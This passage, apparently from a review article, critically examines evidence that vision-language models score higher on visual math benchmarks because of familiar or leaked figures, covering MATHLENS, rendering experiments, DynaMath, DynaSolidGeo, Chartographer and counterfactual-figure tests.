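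RL had no consistent effect on the gap in other models. The gap fell from 5.6 to 1.0 points in R1-Onevision-7B and from 8.0 to 6.1 in OVR. Two models that were trained with RL directly from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, VL-Rethinker-7B and R1-ShareVL-7B, had gaps of 1.9 and 1.3, about the same as their base model's.

### What correlations with other benchmarks show

Chung and colleagues also argue for a familiarity effect by comparing MATHLENS with other benchmarks. They ranked eight models by their scores on each test and computed Spearman's correlation, which is 1 when the models rank in the same order on both tests. Rankings on MathVision correlated at 0.81 with rankings on the source figures but only 0.67 with rankings on the redrawn ones. They take this as a sign that familiar diagram styles help models on MathVision.

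Eight models are too few to support this. Fisher's transformation gives rough 95% confidence intervals of 0.25 to 0.96 for the first correlation and −0.07 to 0.93 for the second. The models also aren't independent, since at least six are versions of Qwen2.5-VL or fine-tuned from one.

The published scores also show that the whole difference comes from a single model. R1-Onevision-7B ranks fifth of eight on the source figures and last on the redrawn ones. The other seven stay in exactly the same order, so without R1-Onevision-7B the two kinds of figure necessarily give the same correlation with any other test:

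| Benchmark | Source figures, 8 models | Redrawn figures, 8 models | Either kind, without R1-Onevision-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MathVision | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.82 |
| MathVista | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.75 |
| MathVerse | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.89 |

For MathVista and MathVerse, the *redrawn* figures have the higher correlation, the opposite of what the familiarity argument predicts. MathVerse should show the predicted pattern most clearly, because it reuses so many older figures. The correlations are therefore not evidence that familiarity inflates MathVision scores, and they don't strengthen the evidence from the gap already observed in R1-Onevision-7B.

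### How much rendering alone can matter

The main alternative explanation to familiarity is that the redrawn figures are harder to read. *Seeing vs. Counting* (Liu, 2026) measures how much a model's accuracy can change when only the rendering of a drawing changes. The test uses drawings such as networks of numbered circles joined by lines, with questions such as how many paths lead from one corner to the opposite one. Liu generated the drawings with software for this test, so a model is very unlikely to have trained on them.

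Liu degraded 170 drawings in ways that included compression, blur and a slanted view, then gave Gemini 3.8 Flash the same 392 questions about each version. In one condition, the model reasoned to an answer in words. In the other, it wrote a program containing the structure it had read from the drawing, and a computer ran the program. These are the numbers of correct answers for some of the versions:

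| Rendering | Reasoning in words | Writing a program |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 257 | 364 |
| Clean, identical requests repeated | 244 | 361 |
| JPEG compression, quality 30 | 242 | 309 |
| JPEG compression, quality 10 | 247 | 346 |
| Strong blur | 246 | 360 |
| Imitation of a photograph | 246 | 330 |

With programs, JPEG compression at quality 30 lowered accuracy by 14 points, and the imitation photograph lowered it by 9. Both losses are larger than any accuracy gap between original and redrawn diagrams in MATHLENS. Unfamiliarity probably didn't cause the JPEG loss, since compressed JPEG images are common online. Most of the other changes had no detectable effect, and the stronger compression at quality 10 did less harm than compression at quality 30. People may therefore be unable to tell by looking at two drawings which one a model is more likely to get wrong.

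Clean drawings can also differ in how easy they are to read. Liu tried other drawing styles on 328 of the questions, and thinner lines with smaller circles raised accuracy with programs from 92% to 98%. That 6-point gain is about the size of the gap for o3 or GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking. The model also missed horizontal lines more often than vertical ones. When Liu rotated the drawings by 90 degrees, misses fell from 56 to 0 for lines that had been horizontal and rose from 0 to 26 for lines that had been vertical. Redrawing a triangle with its sides at new angles could likewise make it easier or harder to read.

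Rendering affects text shown as an image as well as line drawings. In *Reading, Not Thinking* (2026), the choice of font changed accuracy by up to 38 points. Handwriting lowered accuracy the most, while fonts common in training data lowered it little. This is consistent with a familiarity effect, but handwriting is also harder to read. The gap in MATHLENS has the same two possible explanations.

Ordinary image noise may matter less. *VisTIRA* (2026) added blur, noise, compression and slight rotation to images of 5,000 written math problems. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 73.94% to 72.65%, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B's rose from 58.77% to 59.26%. Wang and colleagues reported that GPT-5 dropped 4 points on MathSight when hand-drawn figures replaced the originals. That drop is closer to the gaps in MATHLENS, although MathSight's problems came from unpublished documents.

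### Can legibility explain the gaps?

Liu's results also show how weak reasoning can hide a reading problem. Under the compression, Gemini lost 55 correct answers with programs but only 15 when it reasoned in words, little more than the 13 it lost when Liu repeated the clean requests. When Gemini reasons in words, it often miscounts even after reading the drawing correctly, so many of its reading errors fall on questions it would have missed anyway.

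The same could happen in MATHLENS. As a crude approximation, suppose that a model must first read the figure correctly and then solve the problem. Then

gap ≈ *s* × *d*,

where *s* is its accuracy with a written description and *d* is the difference between the shares of source and redrawn figures that it reads correctly. Suppose that *d* is 7 points for every model. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, with *s* = 0.389, would have a gap of 2.7 points, and o3, with *s* = 0.745, would have one of 5.2. The observed gaps are 1.5 and 5.4. The prediction for GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking is 4.8, and the observed gap is 5.9. All of these differences are within sampling error. Redrawn figures that are slightly harder to read could therefore explain why better reasoners tend to have larger gaps, without any change in familiarity.

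This explanation also accounts for OVR's 8.0-point gap after text-only SFT better than newly acquired familiarity does, because that stage included no figures. The formula predicts a gap of only 4.6 points, but the difference is less than twice the standard error. Familiarity could still explain the gap if the base model already read textbook figures better and stronger reasoning let it benefit more from that advantage. The formula cannot distinguish the two explanations, because *d* could come from either legibility or familiarity.

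Vision-R1 after SFT is harder to explain. Its accuracy with written descriptions was slightly lower than the base model's, so the formula predicts a gap of only 2.5 points, but the observed gap is 7.5. For R1-Onevision-7B after SFT, the predicted gap is 2.6 points and the observed gap is 5.6. The way these models read figures must have changed during multimodal SFT. They are therefore the best evidence in MATHLENS for a familiarity effect, although general damage to their ability to read figures remains possible.

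Claude 4 Sonnet without thinking departs from the formula in the other direction, with a predicted gap of 5.3 and an observed gap of −0.5, so the redrawn figures evidently aren't harder for every model. They could still have been harder for o3, since the same change can affect models differently. In Liu's experiment, JPEG compression at quality 30 reduced the number of drawings that Gemini 3.8 Flash transcribed perfectly from 167 to 153 out of 170, while Gemini 3.6 Flash transcribed 168 perfectly with or without compression.

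### Figures that are not to scale

Chung and colleagues deliberately distort sizes in some of the redrawn MATHLENS figures so that solvers have to reason instead of estimating by eye. In one example, an angle that is obtuse in the problem looks acute in the drawing. They point out that contest figures often carry the warning "not drawn to scale".

Distorting the figures could produce a gap even without familiarity. If a source figure shows a 120-degree angle at roughly its true size, a model can estimate the answer from the drawing or use it to reject an impossible result. A distorted figure removes that help and may mislead the model. Vision-R1 might then have done worse on the redrawn figures because SFT taught it to rely more on appearances, which would be a real weakness but a different one from familiarity.

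Textbook figures are often out of scale too, so the effect depends on how many figures of each kind are distorted, which the team does not report. For the redrawn figures, test builders could easily check this by using the solver's coordinates to compare every labeled length and angle with its drawn size. They could then calculate the score gap separately for accurate and distorted drawings. If the gap appeared only for the distorted ones, visual estimation would be the more likely explanation.

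### The effect of screening

The checkers removed unreadable drawings, so the remaining redrawn figures are probably clearer than typical software output, which makes poor legibility a less likely explanation for the gap. But the 56% pass rate also limits the results to problems that software can draw clearly in seven versions. Crowded figures with many points probably failed more often, and the gap on those could be larger or smaller.

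Because screening kept only the problems that the checkers solved, their accuracy on the benchmark is 100% by design and cannot show whether the redrawn figures are harder. A better check would be to give source figures to one group of new readers and redrawn figures to another, then compare their times as well as their accuracy. If people were equally fast with both, any drop in model accuracy would be harder to blame on the drawings, though models can struggle with details that people hardly notice.

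### Differences in training data

Chung and colleagues acknowledge that the public models they compared in MATHLENS differ in data and settings as well as training method, so the results cannot show that SFT or RL caused a particular change. Isolating the cause would require training the same base model with each method on the same data.

Ordinary leakage may also have affected Vision-R1's results. *Vision-R1* (2025) lists about 10,000 math problems used for RL, from sources that include Geometry3K, one of the datasets behind MATHLENS. The model may therefore have trained on some MATHLENS problems with their source figures and correct answers. If so, part of the final 8.5-point gap could come from recognizing those figures. The RL sources also include MathVision, which would compromise any Vision-R1 score on that benchmark.

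But most of the gap existed before RL, and it grew by only one point during RL. It should have grown much more if the model had learned many answers by associating them with the source figures. The model could still have learned to associate answers with the question's wording or the letters in the figure, which would have raised both scores without affecting the gap.

The SFT stage used data from LLaVA-CoT and Mulberry, two large collections of worked answers to questions about images. Searching them for FormalGeo-7K figures would show whether memory of specific images could explain part of the 7.5-point gap after SFT. If the search found no copies or near copies, a familiar style would be a more likely cause.

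### Separating a known figure from a known style

A redrawn figure differs from its source in both image and style, so comparing the two cannot show which difference mattered. To help separate them, test builders could redraw each problem twice from the same coordinates, once in ordinary textbook style and once in an unusual style. The pipeline in *Synthesizing Multimodal Geometry Datasets from Scratch* already draws new figures according to textbook conventions.

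A problem's figure can be redrawn twice from the same coordinates, once in textbook style and once in an unusual style. A model that remembers particular images should do better on the source figure than on the new textbook-style drawing. A model that is only familiar with the style should do about equally well on those two and worse on the unusual drawing. Because the coordinates are the same, angles, proportions and positions can't explain a difference between the two new drawings, although line width, fonts and label placement still could. Changing the problem's values as well would guard against recall of the old answer.

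MATHLENS can be used to measure legibility because each problem comes with about seven simple questions about individual facts in the figure, such as which of two angles measures 50 degrees. On every type of fact, o3 answered at least 92.8% of these correctly. But the published results don't separate the scores for source and redrawn figures. There are about 6,500 of these questions, so asking them about both versions would show fairly precisely whether a model reads one kind of figure better. Researchers could then train one copy of an open model on textbook-style figures and another on the same problems in the unusual style. If each copy did better on the style it was trained on, legibility alone could not explain the advantage.

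## Generating new versions of a problem by program

Redrawing a figure doesn't change the answer, so a model that remembers it can still get the problem right. Some benchmark builders therefore turn each problem into a short program that picks new values, works out the new answer and draws a matching figure. They call the program a seed question and each problem it produces a variant. Variants make a memorized answer much less useful, but new values can make a problem harder, which complicates comparison with the original.

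### How a seed question works

For a seed question that asks for the perimeter of parallelogram JKLM, originally 22.4, the program would sample new lengths for the bottom side ML, the slanted side LK and the height, then compute the answer as 2 × (ML + LK). It could also generate wrong options as the original question did, using half the perimeter, double the perimeter, and the area. It would draw the figure with M at (0, 0), L at (ML, 0), J at (√(LK² − height²), height), and K a distance ML to the right of J.

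Some sets of lengths don't work, so the program also needs rules for rejecting them:

| ML | LK | Height | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 5 | 6 | Reject: the height can't be longer than the slanted side |
| 5 | 6.5 | 2.5 | Reject: the perpendicular from J would miss side ML |
| 20 | 5 | 2.5 | Reject: the perimeter and the area are both 50, so two options coincide |
| 9 | 5 | 4 | Keep: the perimeter is 28 |

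The perimeter formula gives 28 for both the first and last sets, so a program that only computed the answer would not detect that the first parallelogram cannot exist. The program should also reject any set with a perimeter of 22.4, because a model could answer that variant from memory.

Most such programs take a random seed, a number that fixes all the random choices, so anyone who runs the program with the same seed gets the same variant.

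These variants can be compared with an original problem, unlike the proof problems in GeoChallenge-90K, which software builds from scratch. If a model does much better on the original than on the variants, it may have trained on the original.

### DynaMath

*DynaMath* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2024) generates variants of visual math problems, as researchers had already done with text problems. The benchmark has 501 seed questions on nine topics, including plane geometry, graph theory and statistics. The team took 227 of them from existing datasets, including 107 from MathVista and 27 from MathVision. They collected another 236 from the internet and wrote 38 themselves.

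The programs make seven kinds of change:

- numerical values
- shapes, angles and positions
- the type of function, such as linear or quadratic
- colors
- mathematical symbols
- the structure of a graph or network
- real-life content, such as the dates in a calendar

Each seed question uses only one kind of variation. In 470 of the seeds, the program draws a new figure for every variant. The other 31 keep a fixed image and change only the text, so they offer no protection against a remembered image. About 17% of the seeds can produce more than a million variants, while about 7% can produce at most ten.

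The team generated ten variants per seed, or 5,010 problems, and used three main measures:

- **Average accuracy** is the share of all variants that a model answers correctly.
- **Worst-case accuracy** is the share of seed questions for which it answers all ten variants correctly.
- **Repetition consistency** is the share of repeated answers to the same variant that match the first answer.

These are some of the results, in percent:

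| | Average accuracy | Worst-case accuracy | Repetition consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 63.7 | 34.7 | 94.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.8 | 35.3 | – |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 60.5 | 26.9 | 92.5 |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 55.1 | 28.3 | 98.9 |
| InternVL2-76B | 54.0 | 24.6 | 99.0 |
| People | 77.3 | – | – |

All of these models date from 2024, so the scores are weak evidence of what current models can do. The measures are still useful but easy to misread.

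### Why a low worst-case score does not prove memorization

GPT-4o's worst-case accuracy is 29 points below its average. Both figures come from newly generated variants, so the gap does not measure score inflation. Measuring inflation would require comparing these figures with GPT-4o's accuracy on the source questions.

Worst-case accuracy also falls as the number of variants grows. If GPT-4o had a 63.7% chance of solving each variant, independently of the others, it would solve all ten for 0.637¹⁰ = 1.1% of the seeds. The actual figure, 34.7%, is higher because some seeds are easier for the model than others. It solved about a third of the seeds every time and averaged 44% on the rest. Even a model with 95% accuracy on every seed and no memorized answers would have a worst-case accuracy of about 60%.

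Zou and colleagues argue that random slips don't explain the whole gap, since models usually repeat their answers when asked the same question again. But even rare slips add up over ten variants. GPT-4o changed its answer in about 6% of repeats. If it slipped that often on questions it could otherwise solve, it would get all ten variants right only 54% of the time. For Qwen2-VL-72B, which changed its answer in about 1% of repeats, the same calculation gives 90%, so slips can explain much less of its gap.

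Stable failures are better evidence of a real weakness. For 21.8% of the seeds, GPT-4o solved some variants but gave the same wrong answer to others on every repeat. One seed shows the graph of *f*(*x*) = |*x* − *a*|, and the task is to decide whether the function is differentiable at *x* = 0. The graph has a corner at *x* = *a*, so the answer is yes unless *a* is zero. GPT-4o often placed the corner at zero even when the figure showed it elsewhere.

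A model can fail the same variants consistently for reasons other than memorization, since some variants may be harder to read or solve. The paper describes the variations as no challenge for people, but its human testers got 22.7% of the problems wrong. They answered only two variants per seed, so there is no human score for solving all ten variants of a seed.

### The same answer whatever the figure shows

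A more direct sign of memorization is an answer that stays the same when the figure changes. Zou and colleagues found this in about seven (4.1%) of the 171 questions that Claude 3.5 Sonnet got wrong. One of these asks for the period of a wave shown in the figure. Claude usually answered 2π, even when the period was π or 4π. It still did so when prompted to work from the image and avoid memorized answers.

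However, 2π is the period of the ordinary sine curve found in trigonometry textbooks, so Claude may have fallen back on the typical value without having trained on this test question. GPT-4o's mistake about the corner may have the same explanation, since textbooks usually draw |*x*| with its corner at zero. Both cases therefore fit familiarity at least as well as leakage. An unusual answer would be stronger evidence of leakage. For example, if a model kept answering 22.4 to new versions of JKLM, that pattern would be hard to explain without exposure to the original.

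As in GeoLaux, counting repeated answers can also miss a model that memorized the method rather than the answer. *Reasoning Multimodal Large Language Model* (2025), a paper on contamination, similarly objects that models may still recognize slightly altered questions.

In a small test of how much exposure to one variant helps with another, Zou and colleagues put three variants of a seed in the prompt as examples and then asked a fourth. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 64.5% to 65.3%, and Qwen2-VL-72B's from 53.7% to 57.4%. Including the test question itself among the examples raised accuracy much more, to 73.1% and 77.0% respectively. But a few examples in a prompt are weak evidence of how much training would help, and a developer can train on thousands of variants once a generator is public.

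### DynaSolidGeo

*DynaSolidGeo* (Wu, Lian and colleagues, 2025) compares variants directly with their seed questions. The 503 seeds are solid geometry questions from Chinese university entrance exams, mathematics competitions and training books. For each seed, a Python program writes the question and computes the answer, and a MATLAB program draws the solid. The programs can change lengths, point labels and the camera angle. The team generated three variants per seed, 1,509 problems in total, and accepted numerical answers within 1% of the correct value.

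GPT-5 scored highest, at 70.8%, followed by Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B-Thinking at 65.6%. Every model did worse on the variants than on the source questions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the largest drop, 20.4 points, to 32.7%, which implies about 53% on the source questions. InternVL3.5-8B fell 17.6 points, to 33.1%.

Wu and colleagues see these drops as a sign of contamination and memorization. Chance can't plausibly explain them, because the standard error of the difference is at most about 3 points. But the variants differ from the source questions in more than their values.

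#### Missing answer options

The team rewrote multiple-choice and proof questions so that models had to supply the answer. The paper doesn't state whether the source questions kept their answer options in the comparison. If they did, the models could have gained points on the source questions by guessing.

A rough limit on this effect is easy to calculate. Suppose that a share *m* of the source questions had four options, and that a model guesses on every question it can't solve. If *p* is its accuracy without options, guessing adds

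*m* × (1 − *p*) × 0.25.

For Claude, with *p* = 0.327, guessing would add 16.8 points if every source question was multiple-choice and 8.4 if half were. It could therefore explain much of the 20.4-point drop, but not all of it. Options also help in other ways, such as by letting a model retry when its result isn't on the list.

#### Harder arithmetic

The new values clearly made some problems more awkward. The paper's example program multiplies the lengths by one random factor between 0.1 and 100. The published variants from the first batch all appear to use a factor of 84.5. One asks for the volume of a hexagonal nut with a side and height of 169.0 and a hole of radius 42.25. Dividing by 84.5 gives a side and height of 2 and a radius of 0.5, for which the volume is 12√3 − π/2. In the variant, the volume is about 11.6 million. The geometry is the same, but the variant leaves much more room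 for arithmetic errors.

Some angles in the variants are also given as long decimals in radians, such as 0.5235987755982988 where a textbook would write 30°. A solver has to recognize the angle before using the familiar properties of a 30-degree triangle.

One published seed produces an impossible problem about a cylinder with a base radius of 169.0 and a surface area of 5309.29. The two circular bases alone would have an area of about 179,000. The program seems to have scaled the lengths by 84.5 and multiplied the area by 84.5 as well, instead of by 84.5². The variant from the third batch has the same error. A rule that compared the surface area with the area of the bases would have caught it, but the experts who checked the programs apparently missed it.

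Zou and colleagues had noticed a similar problem in DynaMath. Calculation errors made up 18.9% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's mistakes, and they attribute these errors to random values that weren't chosen to make the arithmetic easy.

#### Thinking models and smaller drops

Models that reasoned at length before answering had smaller drops in DynaSolidGeo. Wu and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning encourages reasoning, while supervised fine-tuning encourages memorization. But longer reasoning also helps with awkward arithmetic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote about 1,000 tokens per answer, compared with 8,500 for GPT-5 and 16,400 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the new numbers may have lowered its score more. In the GeoLaux experiment, where Claude 4.5 used extended thinking, changing the numbers in short plane geometry problems lowered its score by only 4.3 points.

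InternVL3.5-8B doesn't fit this explanation well, since it wrote nearly 14,000 tokens per answer. But the paper's settings list the model as CapRL-InternVL3.5-8B, a version trained to write detailed image captions, so its drop may not be typical of the standard model.

Models trained with reinforcement learning can still show such drops. *VAR-MATH* (2025), which turns text problems from the AMC and AIME competitions into variants, reports substantial declines for these models. Part of those declines may come from stricter scoring, because the benchmark also checks for consistency across versions.

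#### Answers that scaling leaves unchanged

Enlarging a solid changes its lengths, areas and volumes but not its angles or proportions. One seed problem asks for the ratio of a cylinder's surface area to that of its inscribed sphere. The answer is 3/2 in all three published variants, so a model that had memorized the original answer would still be right.

DynaSolidGeo protects some questions from memorized answers much better than others. Angle and counting questions make up 27% of the benchmark, and scaling or relabeling would leave most of their answers unchanged. The drawing program in the paper's example also ignores the random length and always draws a cube of side 1, so the camera angle and labels change but the shape doesn't.

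As another safeguard, the benchmark grades the reasoning as well as the answer. A correct answer counts toward "process-qualified accuracy" only if a language model gives the solution at least 0.75 out of 1. Under this rule, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy fell from 62.0% to 52.6%, while Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B-Thinking's fell only from 65.6% to 65.4%. Grading the reasoning could expose a remembered answer with no valid solution behind it, but it also penalizes a correct solution that skips steps. The judge was another Qwen model, Qwen3-14B, which may have favored solutions written in a style like its own.

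### Chartographer

Neither DynaMath nor DynaSolidGeo separates the effect of a new drawing from that of new values. *Chartographer* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) separates them for charts by testing models on each question with the original chart, a reconstruction that keeps the same data, and ten variants with new data.

GPT-5.2 reconstructs a chart by writing out the chart's data and a program that plots it. The model compares the plot with the original chart and revises the reconstruction up to five times, and people review the difficult cases. A second program then generates new data, and a third computes the answer from that data. This method converted 321 of 335 charts, giving 440 chart-question pairs from three benchmarks.

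The table shows results for two of the 15 models, both released in 2026. Values are percentages.

| Benchmark | Model | Original | Reconstruction | Variants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChartQA | GPT-5.4 | 92.7 | 94.7 | 91.6 |
| ChartQA | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92.7 | 93.3 | 90.5 |
| CharXiv | GPT-5.4 | 77.0 | 75.7 | 80.3 |
| CharXiv | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 66.2 | 75.0 | 69.7 |
| ChartMuseum | GPT-5.4 | 70.4 | 71.8 | 55.4 |
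| ChartMuseum | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.0 | 70.4 | 54.1 |

The reconstruction makes it possible to split the total drop into two parts:

original − variants = (original − reconstruction) + (reconstruction − variants).

For GPT-5.4 on ChartMuseum, the total drop of 15.0 is the sum of −1.4 from redrawing the chart with the same data and 16.4 from changing the data. Redrawing did not hurt the model, so the drop comes from the new data. Claude Sonnet 4.6 shows almost the same split. These results give much better grounds for ruling out a rendering effect than DynaSolidGeo does.

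The drop was small on ChartQA, where both models lost about 2 points or less between originals and variants, and absent on CharXiv, where they gained about 3. If leaked answers had greatly inflated scores on those benchmarks, the variants should have lowered them, unless the variants were also easier. Cleaner drawings may have helped on CharXiv, where the nine commercial models averaged 59.2% on the originals, 65.0% on the reconstructions and 61.6% on the variants.

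#### Old answers and new mistakes

Jiang and colleagues also tested models on variants of charts they had originally answered correctly. A wrong answer is called stale if it repeats the model's original answer, and noisy otherwise. On ChartMuseum, GPT-5.4 answered 63.4% of these variants correctly, while 27.5% of its answers were noisy and 9.1% were stale. Open models gave stale answers more often, 15.8% of the time on average.

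Most failures therefore did not repeat a remembered answer. Even the stale answers may not come from memory, because if a question has only two possible answers and the correct one changes, every wrong answer matches the original answer. But some variants have the same answer as the original, so a remembered answer can count as correct.

In one stale case, colored bands show the ages at which people do various activities, and the question asks which "time waster" lasts longest. The answer changes in the variant, but GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro all answered "Watching TV" for both versions. GPT-5.4 also gave nearly the same explanation both times. The repeated answer could come from memory of the original chart, a guess based on how long people usually watch television, or the same visual mistake made twice.

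If only the originals that a model solved are selected, accuracy should fall on any second test, because some of those correct answers were lucky. The 15 models gave 959 correct answers on the original ChartMuseum charts, and in 744 of those cases (78%) they were right again on the reconstruction. On the variants, they were right about 55% of the time. Roughly half of the variant failures after a correct original answer would therefore have been expected even without new data.

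The team repeated the test twice with five GPT models on ChartMuseum. Of 321 cases in which a model had solved an original but missed at least one variant, 67% recurred in both new runs. Individual failures depend partly on chance, but each model was less accurate on the variants than on the originals in all three runs.

#### Were the new charts harder?

Human reviewers checked all 142 reconstructed ChartMuseum questions and judged 138 to be about as difficult as the originals, two easier and two harder. This check did not cover the variants, at least some of which are clearly harder.

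One question asks in which month metal prices peaked. The answer is May 2024 in the original, but the variant moves the peak to December, which has no label on the axis, so a reader has to work out the month from the labels on either side. GPT-5.4 answered correctly, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose November, the nearest labeled month. We can't tell from their mistake whether they remembered the original.

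The loss also depended on the type of question. When commercial models had solved the original question, they answered 78.7% of its variants correctly if the answer came from text printed on the chart, but only 46.0% if it depended on visual features. Memory could contribute to this difference if the models remember visual impressions. But variants about visual features can also be harder than the originals, because people tend to ask about features that stand out, and random data can make an obvious peak or difference hard to see. This affects questions about printed numbers less.

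#### What geometry could take from it

Geometry benchmarks could use the same three-part comparison. For JKLM, a model would answer the problem with the textbook figure, with a redrawn figure and the old lengths, and with a redrawn figure and new lengths. Comparing the first two versions gives the original-redrawn gap, and comparing the last two gives the effect of changing the values. Benchmark builders could also count how often the model gives the original answer, 22.4, when it is no longer correct.

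Geometry problems would be harder to convert than charts. Almost any set of bar heights makes a valid bar chart, but the lengths and angles in a geometric figure constrain one another. A program that changes one value may have to recompute several others, and some combinations are impossible. MATHLENS already has a solver that finds coordinates from a list of facts, so a seed question's program could give the solver new values and reject any that don't produce a figure. People would still have to check the drawings.

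### Matching the difficulty of originals and variants

As with old and new editions of a contest, a model's score can drop from the original problems to the variants because the original score was inflated, because the variants are harder, or both. To estimate the inflation, a test builder has to keep the change in difficulty small or measure it separately.

Random values usually make a problem's arithmetic harder, because textbook authors choose values that work out neatly. A right triangle with legs of 3 and 4 has a hypotenuse of 5. With random legs of 3.7 and 6.1, the hypotenuse is about 7.13. The calculation is longer, and the solver loses the reassurance of a whole-number result. A better program would draw from a list of sets that work out neatly, such as 8, 15 and 17, which changes the answer but keeps the arithmetic manageable. In solid geometry, multiplying every length by 2 or 3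 would avoid most of the awkward decimals in DynaSolidGeo.

A variant should also require the same steps as the original, use the same units and answer format, and leave a similar distance between the right answer and the closest alternative. *BeyondBench* (2025), a text-only benchmark of generated problems, calibrates difficulty and checks that each problem has a single solution. The same checks would suit visual problems, along with a check that the figure is readable.

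Rules like these can't guarantee equal difficulty, so it helps to give each version to a separate group of new solvers and compare the results, as with redrawn figures. Zou and colleagues tested people only on the variants, so their human score does not show whether the variants are harder than the source questions.

As another control, a test builder could write new seed problems with neat values, keep them private, and generate variants using the same rules as for the published problems. No model could have memorized the private originals, so any drop in accuracy from them to their variants would come from difficulty. Subtracting that drop from the drop on published problems would estimate inflation, much as subtracting a second model's drop does for contests from different years. The published and new problems would need similar topics and solution lengths, because awkward numbers reduce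 accuracy more in long calculations than in short ones.

Results can also vary between batches of variants. Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking scored 49.7%, 59.6% and 57.9% on the three batches in DynaSolidGeo, all generated from the same 503 seeds. The drop from the source questions was therefore about 10 points larger on the first batch than on the second. Generating several batches makes this variation easier to spot, but it doesn't replace using more seeds, because variants of one seed share the same solution and a model that can't find it is likely to fail on all of them.

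## Changing the figure so that the usual answer is wrong

A program that picks new values at random may still leave the usual answer correct. Researchers can instead edit the drawing so that the usual answer is wrong. The result is called a counterfactual figure.

In one GeoQA problem, points A, B and C lie on a circle with center O, angle BOC is 100°, and the task is to find angle BAC. Textbooks usually draw A on the long arc between B and C, where the answer is half of 100°, or 50°. If A moves to the short arc, the answer becomes 130°. The wording fits both drawings, so a solver has to look at the figure.

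A correct answer on the usual figure doesn't show whether a model read the figure. Suppose a model reads a share *v* of figures correctly and gives the usual answer for the rest. On usual figures, its accuracy is *v* + (1 − *v*) = 100%, whatever *v* is. On counterfactual figures that are equally easy to read, where the usual answer is wrong, its accuracy is *v*.

This design tests familiarity with a kind of figure, so it works even if no item has leaked. Park and colleagues also edited images to make another option correct, but they were testing whether models had memorized particular questions. A model could learn to answer 50° from thousands of other circle problems, just as Claude's repeated answer of 2π in DynaMath may have come from ordinary trigonometry textbooks.

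Besides accuracy, researchers often report a bias rate, the share of answers to counterfactual figures that match the usual answer. Random misreadings should produce a variety of wrong answers, whereas a model answering from habit should keep giving the usual one.

### Two figures for one geometry question

The circle problem appears in HC-M3D, a benchmark of 1,851 multiple-choice questions, mostly on plane geometry. Liu, Du and colleagues (2025) introduced the benchmark in *The Role of Visual Modality in Multimodal Mathematical Reasoning*, taking questions from GeoQA, MathVista and a Chinese study website. For 429 questions, annotators added a second figure that looks similar but changes the correct answer.

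One of these questions asks for angle H. GPT-4o read the angle at H as *x* − 5, found *x* = 102, and answered 97. The annotators then swapped the letters G and H in the figure. GPT-4o again wrote that the angle at H was *x* − 5 and answered 97. Its subtraction was right both times, but after the swap it matched the expression to the wrong corner.

These are results for the 429 pairs, in percent:

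| Model | Accuracy over all paired figures | Both figures right | Same answer to both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 45.8 | 19.1 | 42.0 |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 48.3 | 20.3 | 51.5 |
| InternVL2-8B | 38.3 | 16.6 | 34.0 |
| MultiMath | 44.8 | 16.6 | 56.9 |
| Math-LLaVA | 37.2 | 8.4 | 75.3 |

A model that gives the same answer for both figures must be wrong on at least one. If GPT-4o's success on one figure were unrelated to its success on the other, it would get both right 0.458² = 21.0% of the time. It actually did so 19.1% of the time. The two versions share their wording and usually their method, so a model that read the figures well should get both right much more often.

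Models may repeat an answer for reasons other than familiarity. A model that can't solve a problem may make the same guess twice, since the question and options don't change. Some models also seem to choose by letter. MultiMath answered 74.4% of GeoQA questions correctly, but when the team shuffled the options, it kept the same answer only 8.6% of the time, below the 25% expected from random choice. About half of HC-M3D comes from GeoQA, so a preference for certain letters could explain some of the repeated answers. The accuracy column also combines the original and added figures, so it doesn't show whether models did worse on the added ones.

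All the models in the table date from 2024. Newer ones probably handle such edits better, since the models Shi and colleagues tested in 2026 scored similarly on original and edited benchmark images.

Liu and colleagues also looked for a cause in the training data. They repeated the final, mathematical stage of fine-tuning for four models, but shuffled the images so that questions came with the wrong figures. Average accuracy on five math benchmarks fell by only 0.6 to 3.6 points. When they did the same to LLaVA-1.5, a general model, its accuracy on photograph questions in VQAv2 fell from 79.2% to 46.2%. They conclude that mathematical fine-tuning teaches models little about using images. But the comparison exaggerates the difference, because the math models had already trained on 665,000 general examples with the correct images, while LLaVA-1.5 received the shuffled images at that earlier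 stage.

### Naming polygons and counting their sides

In *Forgotten Polygons* (2025), Rudman, Golovanevsky and colleagues tested 13 VLMs on much simpler figures. They generated about 2,000 images of regular polygons with three to eight sides, varying the color, size and rotation. One prompt asked for the name of the shape and another for the number of sides. The table gives the accuracy for naming, then for counting, in percent:

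| Model | Square | Pentagon | Heptagon | Octagon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 97 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 92 / 58 | 49 / 71 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 98 / 99 | 87 / 85 | 0.1 / 10 | 69 / 78 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 100 / 100 | 97 / 99 | 14 / 3 | 99 / 97 |
| Molmo-7B | 99 / 100 | 47 / 7 | 55 / 51 | 87 / 94 |

Most models did very well on triangles and squares but very badly on heptagons, for which they often answered 6 or 8. The underlying language models all gave the right number of sides when the question named the polygon in text, so missing knowledge does not explain the errors.

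Rudman and colleagues conclude that the models recall the number of sides instead of counting. GPT-4o's results only partly fit this explanation. If it had recognized the heptagon and then recalled the number seven, it should have counted the sides correctly close to 92% of the time, not 58%. It was also better at counting the sides of octagons than at naming them. The model may have interpreted the picture separately, and unreliably, for each prompt.

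Unusual shapes provide better evidence of familiarity effects. GPT-4o counted the sides of arrows, stars and plus signs correctly 84–89% of the time, but no model, including GPT-4o, ever correctly counted the sides of an arrow on top of a plus sign. The combined shape is less familiar, but it is also harder to count because it has 15 sides, compared with 12 for the plus sign alone.

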